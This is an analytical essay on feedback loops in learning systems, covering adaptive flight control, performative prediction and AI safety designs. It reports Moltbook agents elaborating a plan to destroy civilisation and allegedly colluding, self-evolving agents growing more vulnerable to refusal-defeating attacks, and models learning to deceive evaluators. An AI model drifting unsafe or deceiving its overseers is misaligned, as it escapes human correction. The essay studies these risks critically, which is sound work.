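Suppose the developers install a classifier that removes unsafe text from the training data and blocks unsafe output, then seal the system off and never update the classifier. If we count the classifier as part of the system's state, the next state still depends only on the current one, so the system is isolated in the paper's sense. But because the classifier never changes, the system never loses the information about human standards that the classifier contains. The agents can learn indefinitely, and none of their output will be unsafe by the classifier's standard.

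Wang and colleagues propose something very similar as a remedy. Their "Maxwell's demon", named after an imaginary creature in physics that sorts molecules, checks the agents' data before each update, and one version uses only hard-coded rules. They consider it external and therefore a break in the isolation, but rules that nobody changes after the start bring no new information from people. Another proposal is to compare the agents with the original model at intervals and restore an earlier version if they have drifted too far. This too can work with information stored at the start. On an ordinary understanding of safety, then, the trilemma applies only to systems in which learning can overwrite everything that holds the safety standard.

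The proof doesn't apply to agents with a fixed filter, but such a filter may not keep people safe. It doesn't prevent the agents from narrowing their range of safe replies, so the divergence can still grow. It also keeps whatever errors it had at the start, and agents that train on what passes may learn to produce more of the harmful text it misses, much as the booking assistant did when a second model vetoed its training conversations.

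### Evidence from Moltbook and from 20 rounds of training

Wang and colleagues support the theorem with cases from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion, Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote scriptures. In a thread about a plan to destroy human civilisation, some agents added details and described this as academic discussion. Other agents took up a proposal to replace English with a compact language built from 256 basic symbols.

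These cases show that agents can encourage each other, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The researchers selected them and made no comparison with a network in which people intervened. Some could also have a more innocent explanation. For example, when one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others warned against using it and advised replacing it at once. The paper counts the exchange as collusion, mainly because those agents also joined in the joking.

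The paper explains the decline by analogy with thermodynamics, where the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system doesn't decrease. In this analogy, safety is an ordered state that decays without outside effort. But in one of the paper's Moltbook examples of failure, an agent repeated the same bland compliment in reply to a call to overthrow humanity. Its replies became less varied, so their entropy fell, in the sense the paper uses for text.

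The researchers also ran two small systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents talked to each other and stored summaries in memory. The researchers tested the systems with 50 harmful requests, combined with an automated attack meant to defeat refusals, and with 817 questions that measure truthfulness.

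Under reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded more often as the rounds went on, and the average harmfulness of replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. With memory, resistance to the attack fell more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. These results agree with the experiments on single self-evolving agents. However, a starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well before any self-training, so safety had limited room to fall further. Twenty rounds are also too few to show whether the decline continues or levels off, as refusal rates did in longer runs of self-training on other models. The paper doesn't report testing the filter or restoring earlier versions, so it doesn't show whether a fixed safeguard can stop the decline.

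### What each argument excludes

| Argument | Does it exclude certainty? | Does it exclude a low probability of failure? | Would revising the constraints help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requisite variety | Yes, for a regulator with too few responses | No, if its responses cover the likely disturbances | Only if revision adds responses or removes disturbances |
| Undecidability | Yes, for a checker of arbitrary programs | No | No |
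| Complex adaptive systems | It makes certainty implausible | It gives reason for doubt if nobody revises the constraints | Yes, if failures are visible and reversible |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Yes, if control is as limited as claimed | It claims to, but the decisive step lacks a proof | Not once the machinery can do without people, according to the argument |
| Self-evolution trilemma | Only under its added assumptions | No | Yes, and a frozen filter may also help |

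The theorems on requisite variety and undecidability rule out only perfect control, and only in the cases they cover. They apply equally to rules written before and after deployment. Steinhardt's argument applies specifically to rules written in advance, because it gives designers a reason to expect that their first attempt will need changes. The trilemma applies only to systems that people never correct, so it doesn't rule out constraints that people revise. It doesn't rule out all unrevised constraints either, because a frozen filter can preserve a safety standard indefinitely.

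Only Landry and Ellen's argument would rule out a low probability of failure even for constraints that people or machines keep revising. It also has the largest gap between its premises and its conclusion. It does raise a fair question about very long periods, because risk accumulates over years as it does over updates. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of failure reaches 63% over 1,000 years. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 0.2%. A safeguard meant to last for ever therefore needs a yearly risk that keeps falling, while one meant to last ten years can tolerate a constant 0.1% a year, or about 1% in total. Even for the ten-year safeguard, designers need a credible limit on how much the environment can change in that time.

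## What adaptive control theory can guarantee in advance

Since the 1950s, autopilot engineers have worked with explicit limits on how far conditions can change. Fast aircraft fly through such different conditions that no single autopilot setting suits them all, so engineers wanted controllers that retune themselves in flight. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field that grew out of this, *adaptive control*. An adaptive controller learns by acting on a system, called the *plant*, and adjusting its own parameters according to how the plant responds. Its actions shape its data from the start, and the field's proofs account for this.

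### A controller with one number to learn

Suppose an aircraft's roll rate x, in degrees per second, changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u$$

where u is the push from the control surfaces and a depends on speed and altitude. The controller doesn't know a. If a is positive, any roll speeds up by itself.

The designers first write down a *reference model*, which describes how they want the aircraft to behave:

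$$\frac{dx_m}{dt} = -x_m + r$$

Here r is the roll rate that the pilot commands, and the model closes about 63% of the remaining gap to it each second. The controller applies u = r − kx, where k is an adjustable gain. If k equalled a + 1, the aircraft would copy the model exactly. Since a is unknown, the controller starts from a guess and updates it by

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma\, e\, x, \qquad e = x - x_m$$

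where e is the error and γ sets the speed of learning. If the aircraft rolls to the right faster than the model, the gain rises and the controller pushes back harder.

To prove that this process can't run away, engineers construct a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is never negative and never increases, like the energy of a ball that rolls in a bowl with friction. With k\* = a + 1 for the right gain, the function is

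$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}$$

The error changes at the rate −e − (k − k\*)x. The first term of V therefore changes at the rate −e² − (k − k\*)ex, and the second at the rate (k − k\*)ex. The parts that contain the unknown gain cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -e^2$$

Since V never rises above its starting value, neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. Suppose the engineers know only that a lies between −2 and 2, and they start with k = 0 and no error. The right gain then lies between −1 and 3, so the first guess is at most 3 away from it, and the error never exceeds 3/√γ. As long as the commands stay bounded, the error also tends to zero. The gain may still be wrong, because many different gains make an aircraft in level flight match the model.

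An earlier update law, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted the gain in whichever direction reduced the current error. It could become unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the measurement. Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that, in hindsight, the MIT rule used only the first term of a Lyapunov function.

The proof depends on several things that the engineers must know beforehand:

- The equation has the right form, and only the number a is missing from it.
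- The value of a stays constant while the controller learns.
- The control surfaces push in the expected direction and as hard as the controller asks.
- The sensor is exact, and no gusts disturb the aircraft.

The convergence theorem for retraining applies only when people respond weakly to the model. This proof allows a strong response, even from an aircraft that is unstable on its own, but the engineers must know the form of that response.

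### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proofs of this kind for many controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that none of the algorithms they examined was fit for practical use. The proofs did not account for the fast dynamics that a model of any physical system omits, or for disturbances such as the hum of mains electricity, which engineers cannot entirely shut out. The proofs also required designers to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the control input and the measured output.

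The roll controller can fail in the way they describe. Let a be 2 and γ be 1, and let the aircraft fly level with the right gain, 3. The equation omits a lag of a tenth of a second in the sensor and another in the motor that moves the control surfaces. It also omits the sensor's error, which makes it read half a degree per second too high. With these lags, the aircraft is stable only for gains between 2 and 12.8. Above 12.8, corrections arrive so late that they cause growing oscillations.

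In level flight the model's roll rate is zero, so the measured error is the sensor reading y. The update law becomes dk/dt = y², so the gain can only rise. The reading can't settle at zero, because the aircraft would then really be rolling at half a degree per second, and with a = 2 that roll would speed up. Instead, the reading's size settles at 1/(k − 2), which shrinks as the gain rises. After about seven minutes, the measured error has fallen from about 1 to 0.09 and the gain passes 12.8. Oscillations follow, making y² larger, and the gain rises even faster. An engineer watching only the measured error would see it improve until shortly before the failure.

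Faster learning makes this worse. Raising the learning rate γ to 9 lowers the proven limit on the error from 3 to 1, but the gain reaches 12.8 in under a minute.

Rohrs and colleagues traced the failure to the update law. It multiplies the error by a measured signal, adds up the products over time, and uses the total as the gain on that same signal. If the error and the signal contain the same frequency, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the total keeps growing. A small persistent disturbance, in the simplest case a constant sensor error, can therefore change the gain without limit.

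A pilot's commands can also cause instability. If they contain a frequency at which the hidden lags delay the response by half a cycle, each correction pushes in the direction the error is already going. Rohrs and colleagues call this part of their argument somewhat heuristic and support it with simulations. Their paper had caused so much discussion by the time it appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 1985 that the journal added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

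### Bursting and persistent excitation

Good control can remove the information a controller needs. Suppose the council's controller adjusts the traffic light at School Lane every day to keep traffic at 200 cars an hour. Each extra second of green lets in 10 more cars, and the controller estimates this effect from recent records. While traffic stays close to 200, the green time hardly changes, so the records contain little information about its effect and chance variation moves the estimate.

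If the estimate has drifted down to 4 when 210 cars come one day, the controller cuts the green time by 2.5 seconds. According to the estimate, this should remove 10 cars, but it removes 25 and leaves traffic 15 below the target. The next correction takes traffic 22.5 above it, and the swings keep growing by half each day. These swings also make the effect of green time obvious, so the estimate returns to 10 and the swings die out, after which the drift can start again.

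Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, described this pattern, called *bursting*, in several widely known algorithms. The missing ingredient is *persistent excitation*, which means that the signal the controller learns from keeps varying. Write φ for that signal, here the difference between the green time and its usual value. It is persistently exciting if there are a fixed period T and a positive number α such that

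$$\int_t^{t+T} \varphi(s)^2\,ds \ \ge\ \alpha \qquad \text{for every } t$$

Every stretch of length T must therefore contain at least a set amount of variation. If the controller has several numbers to learn, it needs several signals that vary independently, because it can't separate the effects of two signals that always move together. In the roll controller, φ is the roll rate, so a pilot who keeps manoeuvring helps the gain converge to its correct value.

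Variation also affects how much harm a disturbance does. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that persistent excitation plays a major role when disturbances combine with dynamics the model omits. The roll controller's gain drifted in level flight, when the controller had almost nothing to learn from except the sensor's error.

A controller must probe the plant to learn about it, but it must also act cautiously to keep the plant stable. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as *dual control*. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that too much attention to either can spoil the other. A lender faces the same conflict when deciding whether to accept a few applicants its model would reject.

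### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15, an American rocket plane, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the third aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that the MH-96 raised its gains while it detected no sign of instability and lowered them when oscillations appeared. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes the MH-96 as operating "at the cusp of dynamic instability".

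On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) describes the sequence of events. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft slowly yawed to the right and went into a spin near the top of its climb. It came out after three turns, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96, its adaptive control system, began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

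Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as X-15-3 had. They conclude that the fault took the aircraft far outside the conditions the controller was designed for, where changing the gains was not enough, and that the oscillations then prevented the MH-96 from correcting the dive. However, the 80% figure was an assumption, and unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never came out of its spin. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky say only that the interplay between the controller and the aircraft might have led to the crash.

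Barshi and colleagues give more weight to people and equipment. Nobody had required tests of the experimental motor under flight conditions. Ground controllers saw signs of malfunction but kept telling Adams that he looked good, and his main display had two modes that were easy to confuse. Adams also forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations. But they also list faults in the controller. Engineers knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design allowed a controller failure to interfere with the pilot's control. In their account, the electrical fault started the accident, and oscillations induced by the controller destroyed the aircraft.

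Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern controller with a stability proof, and it recovered from the same fault in simulation. They claim that with today's methods, every X-15 flight would have been safe. The simulation doesn't support this, because the fault it tested, a loss of control effectiveness, was the kind the controller was designed to handle. A different fault might have broken the proof's assumptions.

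### Repairs to the update law

Engineers have since found several ways to prevent drift. One is a *dead zone*, which stops learning whenever the error is small enough that disturbances alone could have caused it. If the roll controller stops learning at errors below 0.5, its gain stops rising at 4, well inside the stable range. But if the sensor is wrong by 5 degrees per second instead of 0.5, the error doesn't fall below 0.5 until the gain reaches 22, far outside the stable range. A dead zone therefore works only if engineers know how large the disturbances can be. It also leaves small errors uncorrected.

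*Parameter projection* keeps the learned numbers within a known set. If a is at most 2, a gain of 3 is always enough, so the engineers can forbid anything higher. The Lyapunov proof still holds, because the right gain lies inside the permitted range and projection blocks only changes that would move the learned gain away from it.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps a one-variable adaptive system bounded for any command, even when the model omits dynamics from a class that includes Rohrs's example. Most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative or local, and often relied on persistent excitation. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection for larger linear plants, provided the controller can measure the plant's full state.

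Projection is a fixed constraint on the update rule, and it fails if the permitted set is wrong. If ice on the wings raised a to 4, the aircraft would need a gain above 4, which is outside the permitted set.

Deliberate probing prevents drift by supplying the missing variation. The council could lengthen the green time by a second one day and shorten it by a second the next. Traffic would then vary by 10 cars either way, which would keep the estimate close to the true value. Engineers must choose the probing signal carefully, because Rohrs and colleagues showed that commands at certain frequencies can cause instability.

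Limits on the control surfaces need separate treatment. If a surface has moved as far as it can, the aircraft won't match the reference model whatever gain the controller uses, so the resulting error is misleading evidence about the gain. Dydek and colleagues' controller calculates how much of the error comes from this limit and learns only from the rest. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) modifies the update law to account also for how fast the surfaces can move.

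### Keeping the state in a safe set

A bound on the error doesn't guarantee safety if the pilot commands a dangerous roll. Engineers can address this with a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for a chosen positive number α. The aircraft can approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall any further. If the aircraft starts in the safe set, it stays there. When a learned controller proposes a command that breaks the condition, a filter can replace it with the nearest one that doesn't. (Shields for reinforcement learning check actions in a similar way.)

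If the roll rate must stay at or below 10, then h = 10 − x, and the condition becomes

$$u \ \le\ \alpha(10-x) - ax$$

The value of a is unknown, so an *adaptive* control barrier function has to allow for the uncertainty. One version uses the worst value of a that is still consistent with the data. At a roll rate of 10, if a could be anywhere between −2 and 2, the command must be −20 or lower. If flight data narrow the range to between 0.5 and 1, a command of −10 is enough. Learning makes the controller less conservative, but safety doesn't require an exact estimate as long as the true value lies in the range.

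Another version subtracts the parameter-error term of the Lyapunov function from h. The aircraft must then start far enough inside the safe set to allow for the largest possible parameter error, so this version also needs a bound on that error.

Both versions require control surfaces that can push hard enough. If the surfaces can push no harder than −15 and a is 2, no command can hold the aircraft at a roll rate of 10, so the engineers would have to set the roll-rate limit at 7.5 or lower.

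### Controllers that contain neural networks

Researchers have worked on adaptive control with neural networks since the 1990s, and a course by a Boeing engineer, Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, covers it after the one-variable case. The idea is to replace ax with an unknown function and write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

In the simplest design, each φᵢ is a fixed bump-shaped function, the controller learns only the weights wᵢ, and ε is what the network can't represent. The weights enter the equation as the gain did, so the unknown parts cancel in the same way, leaving ε as a disturbance. If ε never exceeds 0.1, the Lyapunov function falls whenever the error is above 0.1, and a dead zone or projection can stop the weights from drifting when the error is smaller.

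The guarantee is therefore weaker. The error needn't go to zero, and the guarantee holds only in a limited region. For example, a large enough network can approximate a continuous function as closely as one likes for roll rates between −10 and 10, but may be badly wrong at 15. Something else, such as a barrier function, has to keep the aircraft in that region. Although a sufficiently accurate network exists, the engineers still have to show that theirs is accurate to within 0.1.

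Guarantees are harder to prove for deep networks because their inner layers learn too. The output isn't linear in the inner layers' weights, so the cancellation leaves extra terms, and the designer must prove a bound on them. Even then, the proof covers only a network that controls a plant whose state can be measured and whose form is known.

### Systems with no safe set to state

The condition on h requires someone to define the safe set and measure the system's distance from its edge. It also requires a limit on everything the model leaves out, because otherwise the worst case is unbounded and no command is sufficient. The traffic light at School Lane comes close to meeting both requirements, since the council can count cars and the number of drivers in town limits how quickly traffic can rise. An AI agent's spending is even simpler if the company's payment system must approve every purchase.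 In that case, h is the money left in the budget, and the agent can't overspend no matter what it has learned.

A recommender that changes its users' tastes has no comparable h, because the company can only estimate those tastes. For a chatbot that trains on approval, the relevant state includes what users believe and how much they depend on it. Nobody has a function that measures how far a conversation is from harming someone, or a proven limit on how quickly one reply can reduce that distance.

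Self-evolving agents also violate the assumption that the equation has a fixed form. An agent that writes a new tool adds an action to u, and that action may affect parts of the world that x doesn't include. In the roll controller, learning changes only one number in the equation.

A developer could still use projection to keep a language model's weights within a set distance of their original values. This would limit how much the model could change in one sense, but the Lyapunov proof also requires the right weights to lie inside the permitted set, and nobody knows where the right weights for a chatbot are.

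## Designs that weaken the feedback

Adaptive controllers can cope with strong feedback because engineers know the form of the plant's response. When nobody knows that form, designers can try to weaken the feedback instead by changing how the learner's outputs affect the environment, which data the learner receives, or how those data change the learner.

### Freezing the model

When a company stops updating its model, the model no longer learns from new data. People then use the same model that the engineers tested, and the risk from updates stops accumulating.

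Freezing a forecast can make it more or less accurate than retraining it would. If each extra car in the traffic app's forecast keeps 1.2 cars away, a forecast frozen at 500 is wrong by 100 every morning, while nightly retraining leads to errors of 1,000. If each extra car keeps only half a car away, retraining removes the error within days, while a forecast frozen at 800 stays wrong by 200.

Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing an agent's policy in what they call *measurable deployment*, where the environment is too complex for the agent to find the best policy but a reward signal still measures how well it is doing. They accept that a checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn. But when they simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a learner that kept adapting maintained its performance.

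The learner doesn't cause the pendulum to rust, so the pendulum is weak evidence about systems that change their own data. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases with a trustworthy reward signal, but they count click-through rates as reliable feedback. They also cite recommenders that change users' preferences as a reason never to stop learning. If a recommender changes what users click on, clicks no longer independently measure how well it serves them, and further learning may make it better at causing those changes.

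A company can also freeze its model, keep collecting data and let people decide when to retrain. Behdin and colleagues object that human judgement then limits when and how the system learns. That limit is a drawback for a traffic forecaster, but it may be worth having for a chatbot that uses approval as its training signal.

### Slower and smaller updates

A company can keep learning but deploy less often, as in lazy deploy. The updates it makes offline, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call private updates, don't change the environment. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that each deployment burdens users, who have to adapt to the new model. But deploying less often also makes the company slower to react to outside change.

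Deploying less often can also help when the loss isn't bowl-shaped, as with neural networks. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) gives an upper limit on the slope the loss can still have on current data when training ends. This slope would be zero at a stable model. If the company deploys after every update, the limit is proportional to ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If it makes many updates between deployments, the limit is proportional to ε², so halving the sensitivity cuts the limit to a quarter instead of a half.

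The company can also make each update smaller. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a result in which training with a cap on the slope at each step still converges to a stable model under the usual conditions. Updating less often doesn't have the same effect. When the app's drivers responded gradually, retraining every fourth night made the swings worse because the forecast still moved the whole way each time.

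Neither approach changes the outcome of a self-fulfilling loop. The shop that kept cutting promotion because demand had fallen would still lose all its customers if it made only half of each recommended cut. Promotion would take 18 rounds instead of 9 to fall below a tenth of its starting level. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to find out why demand is falling.

Some companies skip an update unless it promises a large enough gain. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform that has an estimate m₀ of what users like and adopts a new estimate m only if

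$$h(1) - h\big(1-(m-m_0)^2\big) > K$$

where h converts the quality of the match into a payoff and K is the cost of updating. Suppose h(x) = x and K = 0.04, so the platform updates only if its estimate moves by more than 0.2. Ordinary feedback that moves the estimate by 0.15 changes nothing. But if feedback during a temporary intervention moves it by 0.25, the platform adopts a new policy, which may outlast the intervention. A threshold can therefore block many small changes and still let a short disturbance have a lasting effect.

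### Measuring one's own effect

To find out how much its model has influenced its data, a company needs data from people the model didn't affect. It can choose a *held-out group* at random and serve that group without the model. Retraining on data from this group alone removes the model's direct effect from the training data.

In the hospital example, the alerts halved the death rate, so the retrained model stopped issuing them. The hospital could instead withhold the alert from 100 of every 1,000 patients with the warning sign and retrain on those 100. The model would then keep predicting a risk of about 40%, but about 20 of those 100 patients would die who would have lived with extra care. With only 100 patients, chance could also put the estimate ten percentage points too high or too low. Held-out groups are easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the model helps.

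They also work badly when the groups affect each other. Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, had this problem when it tested a learner that matches drivers to riders. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. Every few seconds, Lyft collects the unmatched requests and available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and chooses the matches with the highest total weight. The learner sets the weights by estimating V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at seven in the morning and go on to earn $300 and $150, the estimate is the average, $225.

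After a trip from s to s′, the learner updates its estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma^{d}V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

Here r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, γ discounts later earnings and α is the learning rate. Suppose a $45 trip takes the Oakland driver to a part of San Francisco with a value of $200. Without discounting, the trip is worth $245, which is $20 more than Oakland's current value of $225, the average prospect there. With a learning rate of 0.1, Oakland's value rises by $2 to $227.

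If Lyft had given the new method to half of its users in an ordinary A/B test, the method would have spread drivers more evenly through the city and benefited the other half too, biasing the estimate. Lyft instead used a *switchback experiment*, which turns the method on and off for everyone in a region. In a simplified version with one-hour blocks, Lyft randomly chooses whether to use the new method in the first hour and does the opposite in the second. It continues in pairs through the week and reverses the whole schedule the next week. It discards data from around each switch, when the previous method still affects where drivers are.

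Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new method was switched on, so Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours. That allows fewer than 42 blocks per region each week, compared with 168 one-hour blocks, so the experiment has to run longer. Lyft ran the test for a month in every region. The new method produced a 13% reduction in the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver and a 3% reduction in cancellations by riders. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

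A switchback detects effects that appear and fade within hours. If better matching persuades more people to drive for Lyft or to give up their cars, those changes build up over months and affect both kinds of block, so the comparison misses them. Behdin and colleagues describe the experiments as a check on safety as well as performance, but the published results cover only service, ratings and revenue.

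### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A designer can also try to stop rewarding the learner for changing people. Context swapping and Carroll and colleagues' extra measures of users' tastes both had this aim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training never depends on the effects of its answers.

The predictor estimates the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given a fixed dataset and a stated set of starting beliefs. The dataset records most text as something that somebody said, to discourage the predictor from imitating people. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about the Earth's motion, and the predictor must separately estimate the probability that the claim is true.

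Bengio and colleagues call the predictor *disinterested* because its training must not reward, rank or select it for the consequences of releasing its answers. The same rule applies when the company chooses which saved version to keep. The predictor may still forecast those consequences, and its training penalises it for inaccurate forecasts.

They also state this requirement as a symmetry, in which training must treat two sets of possible futures alike if they are equivalent under the starting beliefs. The protection this gives depends on which futures are equivalent. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and forecasting a rise makes a rise more likely. A predictor with this symmetry can't push the number towards 10 from both sides, but it could still hold the number at zero, because swapping up and down leaves that behaviour unchanged.

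A prediction can change its own truth, so the design has a rule for what to release. If Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for statement y given information x, and Q̃ is the released answer, then a released value q must satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

The expression do(…) means that the released answer is set to q. The answer q must still be correct according to the predictor's estimate, which includes the effect of releasing it.

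This condition can have several solutions. Suppose 30% of transplant patients at the hospital with the 10% cut-off for ECMO would survive with the machine. If the released answer is close to 0%, the patients don't get ECMO and die. If it is 30%, they get ECMO and 30% survive. Both answers are correct once released, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the *scaffold*, the code around the predictor, which must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as choosing the answer with the lower predicted harm.

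There may also be no forecast that is correct once released. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a jam if the forecast chance is below 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, 50%, although this is 40 percentage points too high.

Retraining searches for a consistent forecast by exposing people to one wrong forecast after another. This design searches for one before releasing any forecast, but it depends on the predictor's model of how people respond. The hospital's records contain no transplant patients on ECMO, so the predictor would need other evidence to arrive at 30%.

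### The safety claim and what it assumes

The scaffold also contains a *guardrail*. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise in probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

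A predictor counts as dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm above an overall limit, as judged by the exact Bayesian posterior. The main theorem states that at every step of training

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \ \le\ C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among randomly initialised predictors, and C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion of these predictors is dangerous at each level of loss, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

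The proof is simple arithmetic, so the claim depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm requires many coordinated errors and training gives no direct signal in favour of those errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one blind spot, such as underrating the harm of flattery, could cause most of the errors together. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence this calculation is weak evidence that R_shell is small.

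The argument has several other assumptions and limits:

- Neither number is directly computable in practice. Tests could show that R_shell is large, but they can't certify that it is small.
- Many harmless-looking releases must not add up to a large harm. If the threshold is 0.1 and 100 releases each add 0.09 to the log-odds, a harm with a chance of one in 10,000 can reach 45%.
- The causal mechanisms that govern the future must already have been at work in the past. This is a demanding assumption if deployment produces new kinds of behaviour.
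- The starting beliefs and data must be neutral, and the data must contain enough information to recognise the danger. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for preparing the data but no finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using such a predictor to supervise other systems, for example by forecasting the effects of installing a software patch that an agent has proposed. It also calls for independent verification and operational controls around the predictor.

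The feedback loop can still continue between training runs, because observed effects of the predictor's answers may end up in its successor's training data. A company that chose among successors by their sales would also reintroduce selection for consequences, which the design excludes.

### Steinhardt's proposals

Steinhardt's comparison with cities and ecosystems led him to suggest principles for building neural networks. They rest on analogy, not on experiments with networks.

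One design replaces gradual incentives towards bad behaviour with sharp penalties. A low dose of antibiotics lets some bacteria survive and evolve resistance, so doctors should use enough to kill them all. Similarly, a model that starts with careless evaluators could learn to fool them, then get better at deception as they improve. Steinhardt would start with good evaluators, so that small steps towards deception are never rewarded.

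Penalising the behaviour works only if the evaluators detect it. A penalty slightly larger than the gain makes cheating unprofitable if they catch it half the time, but the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain if they catch it only 1% of the time. A reliable penalty can also move the problem elsewhere, as the veto did with the booking assistant.

Steinhardt also suggests training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, in the hope that they learn limited aims in general. For a recommender, this would remove the reward for engagement above a set level. All three of Carroll and colleagues' recommenders scored above 5 for engagement, so a cap of 5 would rate them equally. The cap would remove the advantage of the recommender that changed its users most, without giving one to the recommender that respected their initial tastes.

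Steinhardt's third suggestion is to use diverse systems, which are less likely to share the same unwanted goals and could act to stop one another. He acknowledges that diverse goals could also make the systems behave worse as a group. Using systems from separate companies doesn't guarantee diversity. Suppose two traffic apps each serve half the drivers, and together their forecasts produce the factor of 1.2. Errors still grow by 20% a day if both apps refit fully to the same count every night, but eventually shrink by about 22% a day if one moves its forecast only halfway to the count.

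He would also avoid positive feedback, especially where it speeds up the growth of a system's capabilities or changes its goals. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models a mild version of this remedy. Its recommender reinforces users' opinions until they split into extremes, but occasional recommendations that differ from those opinions weaken the loop. Suppose personalised items increase a user's distance from a neutral opinion by 20% each round, while random ones bring it back to zero on average. If a quarter of the items are random, the average distance shrinks by 10% a round (0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9). This lowers engagement, because users see more items they didn't want.

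Steinhardt's last suggestion is that developers avoid building some systems, or build them only with strong justification and safeguards in place. Synthetic biology already has such a norm for dangerous organisms, and he would apply it to many systems that copy themselves or evolve quickly. Not building a system prevents the loop from starting, but it gives up the system's benefits and works only if other developers also refrain.

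### What a frozen model leaves behind

People respond to a model's outputs whether or not it is still learning, and how they respond can limit its influence on them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a recommender that always shows the same item, at +1 on a scale of opinion, to a user who starts at −1, and compares three ways the user might respond. A user who keeps consuming at a steady rate drifts furthest from the original opinion. One who consumes less and less returns to that opinion but eventually gets nothing from the platform. One who adjusts consumption to limit the drift stays near the original opinion and benefits most.

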